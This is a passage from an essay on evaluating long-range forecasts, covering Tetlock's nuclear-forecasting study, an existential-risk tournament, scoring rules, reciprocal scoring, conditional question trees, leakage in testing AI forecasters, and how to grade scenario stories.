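Tetlock and colleagues checked whether a slightly different history would have changed their results. The specialists kept their advantage when Iran was counted as a nuclear power from 2008. On a separate question, specialists in 1997 gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. A nuclear war in that time would have reversed the result, with the specialists scoring worse (0.85 against 0.73). People who correctly think a disaster is unlikely will score better than more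 worried people in almost every possible history, but in the most important case, where the disaster happens, they will score much worse.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other faults in the study. The samples were small and the measure of expertise was crude. Forecasters had about a minute for each country and could choose only multiples of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers had also picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to "easy questions in a placid period of history."

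They fitted curves to the scores and projected that nuclear specialists forecasting even a century ahead would still beat a forecaster who always says 50%. That forecaster is easy to beat when events are rare, because someone who always says zero also does better if fewer than a quarter of the events happen.

The study refutes the claim that nobody can forecast anything in world politics 25 years ahead, but it gives less reason for optimism about forecasting new technologies. Nuclear weapons were over forty years old in 1988, and specialists could track which governments had programs to build them. A forecaster of an uninvented technology has no such list of candidates, and often no base rate.

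### The 2022 tournament and AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected long-range probabilities along with short-range ones that researchers could score sooner. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Many of the experts specialized in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. Participants answered questions about dates from 2024 to 2100, first alone, then in teams, and later in teams that combined the two groups. The organizers encouraged them to persuade one another as well as to be accurate.

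AI specialists and superforecasters did little to persuade each other during months of discussion. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

In 2025 the institute reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress in their short-range forecasts. The superforecasters had on average given a 2.3% chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%, close to Christiano's 8%. Both groups had also given low probabilities to the scores that AI reached on several benchmarks, and the superforecasters had again given lower ones than the experts.

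The Olympiad result alone favors the experts' forecast by a factor of 3.7. The benchmark questions don't multiply that factor several times, because most of the surprises had the same cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. Across all subjects, the report found that the two groups were about equally accurate, and that people who did well on the short-range questions didn't have systematically different views about extinction. The scores therefore don't help much in choosing between the extinction forecasts of 3% and 0.38%.

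In 2026 the institute, which now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters who rely on such panels have good reason to raise their estimates of benchmark scores. They would need a separate argument to predict large economic effects correspondingly sooner, because adoption has been slower than progress on benchmarks.

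The older studies don't support a general rule that experts are too cautious about technology either. Kahn and Wiener expected too much in most fields, and Fye et al. and Mullins both found that forecast dates were about as likely to be too early as too late. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in some climate technologies.

### Single paths against several scenarios

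None of these studies compares forecasts from a single expected path with forecasts from several scenarios over ten years or more. Kahn and Wiener came closest to providing material for such a comparison by publishing a surprise-free projection with eight variations, but Albright graded only their list of innovations. In the thirty-year study of mental health care, researchers called the 18 items scenarios but scored each one as a separate prediction that something would or wouldn't happen.

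Some of the writers Kott and Perconti drew on said which developments depended on others. Removing these caveats made the forecasts easier to grade, but it also prevented graders from checking whether conditional forecasts were more accurate than unconditional ones.

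## How can a long-range forecast be judged before its outcome is known?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 before 2050, but critics can find some of its faults now. Its probabilities may be inconsistent, other skilled forecasters may disagree with it, or early events may not match it. None of these checks measures accuracy directly, and nobody has shown that forecasters who pass them in 2026 will be right in 2050.

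### Do the probabilities fit together?

By the compounding formula given earlier, a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war becomes 63.4% over a century. A forecaster might instead average the yearly risks and get 1%, or add them and get 100%. A critic can reject either answer without waiting to see whether there is a war, because neither follows from the forecaster's own beliefs.

Tetlock and colleagues tested whether their experts' forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders were consistent across time periods. From each person's five-year forecast, they calculated what the 10- and 25-year forecasts should have been if the risk was constant. For example, someone who said 20% for five years, 50% for 10 and 80% for 25 should have said 36% and 67% for the two longer periods. On average, the experts' longer forecasts were 8 percentage points from the constant-risk figures and 10 points from the figures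 produced by simply adding up the five-year risk. Most forecasts that started at 10% or more rose too little over time. The nuclear specialists, who were also more accurate than the other forecasters, came closest to the constant-risk figures.

A coherent forecast can still be wrong, because correctly compounding the wrong yearly risk gives a wrong total. A forecast can also depart from the formula for a good reason. Someone who gives a technology a 5% chance of arriving within 10 years and a 40% chance within 25 implies a yearly chance of about 0.5% at first and 3% later. That makes sense if they expect research to speed up, so a critic should ask what they think will change after the tenth year.

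The formula also gives too high an answer when the forecaster doesn't know the yearly risk. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. Using the average of 1% gives a 63% chance over a century, but the correct figure is about 43%, which is half of the 86.7% chance at a yearly risk of 2%.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasters need to agree on a scoring rule before the outcome is known, and the choice matters most for rare events. The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score. A forecaster who gives an event the probability *p* scores −ln(*p*) if it happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score.

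| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

If an unlikely event happens, the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecaster who said 1% from one who said 0.1%, although the first thought it ten times as likely. The logarithmic score puts them 2.3 points apart. If the true chance is 1%, the forecaster who said 0.1% can expect a Brier score less than 1% worse than the other's, but a logarithmic score 25% worse. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend logarithmic scoring to anyone who wants forecasters to avoid underestimating the chance of catastrophes.

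The penalty is infinite for someone who gives 0% to an event that happens. Tetlock's experts could answer only in multiples of 10%, and the researchers had told them to round very small chances down to zero. To avoid infinite penalties, they scored every zero as 1%, which made the penalty for each such miss 4.6 points. Using 0.1% would have made it 6.9. Tetlock and colleagues now suggest asking whether the event will ever happen and, if so, by what dates its chance of having happened reaches 25%, 50%, 75% and 99%. Forecasters can then express a small risk without choosing between 0% and 10%.

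Very small probabilities also depend on how reliably the judges will settle the question. If a forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance but thinks there is a 1% chance that the judges will wrongly say it happened, the best answer is about 1.1%.

A logarithmic score can't show who was right about a rare event until enough similar events have had the chance to happen. A forecaster who gives each event a 0.1% chance will score better than one who gives it 1%, unless at least one in about 255 of the events occurs. Forecasts of human extinction can't be compared this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to score them.

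### Predicting what other good forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring judges a forecast against other people's forecasts instead of the unknown outcome. Organizers divide forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each group expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both to choose.

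Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other could also settle on a lazy answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. If all three write zero without doing any work, they match perfectly and win the prize. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always researches the question properly, the others have to do the same to match that person.

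Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about subjects such as vaccinations, oil prices and the weather, all of which would be settled by the end of the month. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third had only a random prize draw. The table gives each group's median error, measured so that the average in the group without an accuracy prize is zero. Lower numbers are better.

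| Basis of the prize | Error of the central estimate | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring for central estimates and slightly worse for full ranges. This is good evidence that people make an effort when scored this way. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for forecasts for 2050, because participants had a link to past data for each question and the superforecasters were good at questions of this kind.

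The second experiment shows how the method can fail. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters to predict US deaths from COVID-19 as things stood and under 13 possible policies or combinations. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings).

Both years turned out much worse than the forecasters expected. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was about 379,000, which was still within their range, at about the 75th percentile. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams had all drawn on published epidemiological models, medical research and news, so they could agree with each other and still be wrong because of errors in those sources.

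The rankings are harder to check, because nobody can rerun 2020 with a different policy. Later research supported the forecasters' view that banning large gatherings did relatively little. But the forecasters considered a three-week stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders compared with other measures. Karger and colleagues reply that the hypothetical order was stricter than most real ones.

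The prize can also discourage a better-informed forecaster from reporting what they believe. In the paper's model, forecasters care about being right and about matching the others, so their best answer is a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect the others to say. If a forecaster believes 20%, expects the others to say 5% and cares three times as much about matching them as about being right, the best answer is (20 + 3 × 5)/4, or about 9%. After the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of the 19 people who answered a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the differences averaged only 15%.

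For AI risk, the result would depend heavily on which group's forecasts the organizers asked people to predict. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, the median AI specialist put the risk of extinction about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. Rewarding people for matching either group's forecasts can't show which group is right.

A variation avoids this problem by asking forecasters to predict how several opposing groups will answer. Scoblic and colleagues identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be able to predict each school's forecasts. This tests whether people understand views they reject, and organizers can score it immediately.

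### Which early events would tell the futures apart?

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with probabilities, using clusters of short-run questions as early signs of which scenario is coming true. Convergence Analysis makes the related point that a strategy for AI will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners need to forecast which set is more likely.

Suppose each of five events has a 60% chance in scenario A and a 30% chance in scenario B. If four of them happen and one doesn't, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of about 9 (2⁴ × 0.4/0.7). But this calculation assumes that the events are independent within each scenario. If those four always happen together, they count as one event, and the factor drops to about 1.1 (2 × 0.4/0.7).

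In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, published *AI Pathways*, which attached questions on the forecasting site Metaculus to two scenarios for AI. Readers can use these questions to check the scenarios against events long before the scenarios end. The answers can be evidence for one scenario over the other only if the two imply different answers, and real events may follow neither.

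The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how useful such questions are. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cut the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The interviewers asked which event with at least a 10% chance of happening in the next few years would most increase that risk, then repeated the question for later dates. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how high they would put the extinction risk if it did or didn't happen.

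McCaslin and colleagues use these numbers to calculate a question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster can expect to improve their logarithmic score on the final question by learning the answer. Let *p* be the current probability of the final outcome, *c* the chance that the early event happens, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ the forecaster's new probability if it does and if it doesn't:

value of information = *c* × *D*(*q*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*q*₀, *p*)

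*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The worried forecaster in the earlier example about cruxes would move from 20% to 29% if an event with a 40% chance happened, and to 14% if it didn't. *D* is 0.0230 for the rise and 0.0123 for the fall, so the value of information is 0.4 × 0.0230 + 0.6 × 0.0123, or about 0.017. Learning the final outcome would have a value of −0.2 ln(0.2) − 0.8 ln(0.8), or 0.50. Learning the answer to the early question would therefore remove about 3.3% of the forecaster's uncertainty on average.

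A more dramatic event can be less informative. If an event would raise the same forecaster's estimate from 20% to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening, learning whether it happens removes about 2.3% of the uncertainty on average, because the answer will almost certainly be no. Interviewers found that experts tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events.

Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. The sites' questions were a fairly weak comparison, since users hadn't chosen them for this purpose. The most informative question overall, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective, removed only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, so much of what they wanted to know about 2100 would still be unknown in 2050.

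These figures are rough because they come from eight people who spent no more than a minute on each question. They also measure what people *expect* to learn. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that once the first questions are settled in 2030, researchers could check whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast the extinction question, four of the most informative early signs, and how each sign would change the risk.

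A question may be informative to one person and useless to another. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on the study, described earlier, of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group's best questions tended to be about aligning AI with its developers' goals, while the unworried group preferred questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the unworried group, but they said real demonstrations would.

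Two people may also break the problem into different parts. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests borrowing the structure of another person's model and filling in your own probabilities. If you then get an answer you don't believe, one of you may have left out a step.

### Bets, excuses and near misses

Tetlock and colleagues doubt that more data alone will settle the argument over whether experts can forecast decades ahead, because skeptics can dismiss good results by saying the questions were easy, and optimists can dismiss bad results by saying the researchers rushed the experts. They therefore propose that opponents design a study together, show that they can state each other's arguments fairly, agree in advance on which excuses they will allow, and stake their reputations on the result.

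The bet has to include numbers. In one example, skeptics give a 10% chance that specialists will beat others at forecasts beyond 25 years by more than 0.3 standard deviations, and optimists give it 50%. If it happens, the odds in favor of the optimists rise fivefold. If it doesn't, the odds in favor of the skeptics rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

The sides should also state how much they trust the study. Suppose, for example, that skeptics expect an advantage of zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and optimists expect 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The nuclear specialists' actual advantage was 0.4. If both expectations follow bell curves, that result is about 800 times as likely on the optimists' view as on the skeptics'.

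Few skeptics would accept such a large change after one small study, and they might reasonably suspect a flaw in it. If both sides had said beforehand that there was a 5% chance of a flaw that would make any result from −0.5 to 0.5 equally likely, the factor would be about 21. That is still large, but the skeptics would have had to state their doubts before seeing the result.

To discourage people from backing out, Tetlock and colleagues propose "Lakatosian scorecards", named after the philosopher who judged research programs by whether their defenses led to new discoveries. Reviewers grade each side on "threat deflection", or how forcefully it dismisses unwelcome findings, and on "generativity", or whether it offers new, testable ideas. People who dismiss a finding without suggesting a test get the worst grade.

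For example, specialists did no better than others at forecasting border changes. Both groups worked under the same rushed conditions, so the rush is a weak explanation for this result. Optimists could argue more plausibly that scientists understand how to build a nuclear weapon better than they understand why borders move. Reviewers should credit this argument only if the optimists name other well-understood subjects in which specialists ought to do better.

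According to the paper, the grades are partly subjective because reviewers may disagree about whether a defense is dogmatic or sensible. Nobody has tested whether theories with good grades produce better forecasts.

When a deadline passes, forecasters may also argue that the event nearly happened. Tetlock and colleagues addressed this argument by changing the outcome and rescoring everyone. Among alternative nuclear histories for various countries, they judged only Iran's getting the bomb to be at least moderately plausible. Counting Iran as a nuclear power slightly increased the specialists' advantage over other forecasters, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Even an imagined arms race that spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya reduced the advantage only to 0.36. On borders, the gap between specialists and others stayed small when the researchers counted the failed secessions of Quebec,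 Scotland and Kurdistan as successes.

These checks help determine whether a conclusion depends on one lucky event, but using them to give individuals extra credit is riskier. Suppose one person gave an event a 60% chance and another gave it 10%, and it didn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.01. If a judge decides that the event had an even chance, their expected scores become 0.26 and 0.41, and the first person now has the better score. Judges should therefore set the rules before the deadline and rate how close the event came to happening without seeing who forecast what.

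### Testing AI forecasters on past questions

Researchers can't fairly test people's forecasting on past events because people already know what happened. An AI language model learns mainly from text written before a cutoff date, so researchers can ask it about later events and score the answers immediately. One group trained a small model to forecast and tested it on events from May to August 2025. The model rivaled much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration, and its long-range predictions became more consistent with one another.

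Researchers have also automated question writing, which was one of the most demanding parts of building conditional trees. One system started from 2,500 texts and topics and produced about 14,000 detailed questions, of which 1,499 passed its checks for quality and duplication. A large set of questions is less informative than its size suggests when the questions cover the same few months, because a single war or election can decide the answers to many of them.

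The main danger is leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the model. The model's training data may run past its stated cutoff. A search engine may return an old article that an editor later updated, or rank an old article highly because of what happened later. If a fifth of the questions leak and the model answers those perfectly, a true Brier score of 0.20 will look like 0.16.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects settled questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?" The answer to each must be yes, because a no can't be final until 2030. A model that always guesses yes will therefore seem very good at forecasting.

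Researchers can reduce leakage by letting the model search only a saved collection of old web pages, as in the 2025 test *Bench to the Future*. Another test, ForecastBench, avoids leakage by using questions whose answers nobody knows yet, but researchers then have to wait for the answers, as they do with human forecasters.

So far, these tests cover only weeks or months. To test a thirty-year forecast in 2026, somebody would need a capable model trained only on text from before 1996. The people writing the test questions would still know which technologies later mattered, so they would have to take the questions from documents of the time.

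### Grading a story

A mainline forecast or scenario contains many claims. To score it, graders should first separate these claims and word each one so that a clairvoyant could say whether it was true without asking what it meant. Tetlock and colleagues admit that some of their questions failed this test, because people could dispute when a country had formally declared itself a nuclear power.

Next, the author should give each claim a probability, and someone should set the weights and a baseline. The baseline could be a trend, a base rate or the answers of informed people who haven't read the story. The table shows an invented story about a drug that slows aging.

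| Claim | Author's probability | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large trial succeeds by 2031 | 70% | 40% | Yes |
| A regulator approves the drug by 2033 | 60% | 20% | No |
| Spending on aging research keeps growing | 95% | 95% | Yes |
| A government raises its pension age because of the drug by 2035 | 50% | 10% | No |

With equal weights, the author's Brier score is 0.18, worse than the baseline's 0.10. But if the trial gets 60% of the weight, approval 20% and the other two claims 10% each, the author scores 0.15 and the baseline 0.23. A grader who chooses the weights after seeing the results can therefore decide which forecast scores better. The grade for *AI 2027* likewise depended on how its authors weighted their predictions.

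Graders can't use the claim about research spending to tell whether the author forecasts better than the baseline, though it would raise a simple count of correct predictions. A government is unlikely to raise its pension age because of a drug that no regulator has approved, so an author who wrongly predicts approval will probably lose points on the pension claim too. Graders can avoid penalizing the same mistake twice by adding "if a regulator approves the drug" to the pension claim and dropping the claim when that doesn't happen.

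Scoring each step also reveals errors that can't be seen in a single probability. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other reverses the two numbers. Both arrive at 18%, but the first understands the weapons program better and the second understands the regime better, which would be useful to know when forecasting North Korea's next decade.

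Graders still have no settled method for judging long-form forecasts, partly because they disagree about what these forecasts are for. If a forecast is meant to predict events, graders should compare its claims with a baseline. If it is meant to prepare people for something they had overlooked, it can succeed without coming true, and its worst fault may be leaving out a development, which won't appear in a list of its claims.

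Graders also have no agreed way to reward detail. A story with fifty specific claims has more chances to be wrong than one with five safe claims, and two authors rarely make claims about the same things. Giving both authors the same questions makes their scores comparable but leaves out anything only one of them thought of.

Reviewers can also judge a forecast's reasoning. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Tetlock and two co-authors propose testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgments of long-range scenarios, the quality of explanations, and other things that can't be scored objectively. This could make reviewers more careful, but if they all find a vivid story convincing, they will predict one another's praise correctly even if its reasoning is weak.

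To find out which of these grades are reliable, researchers would have to grade many stories early on and compare the grades with what happened decades later. The old collections of forecasts described earlier are a poor substitute because few of them include probabilities.
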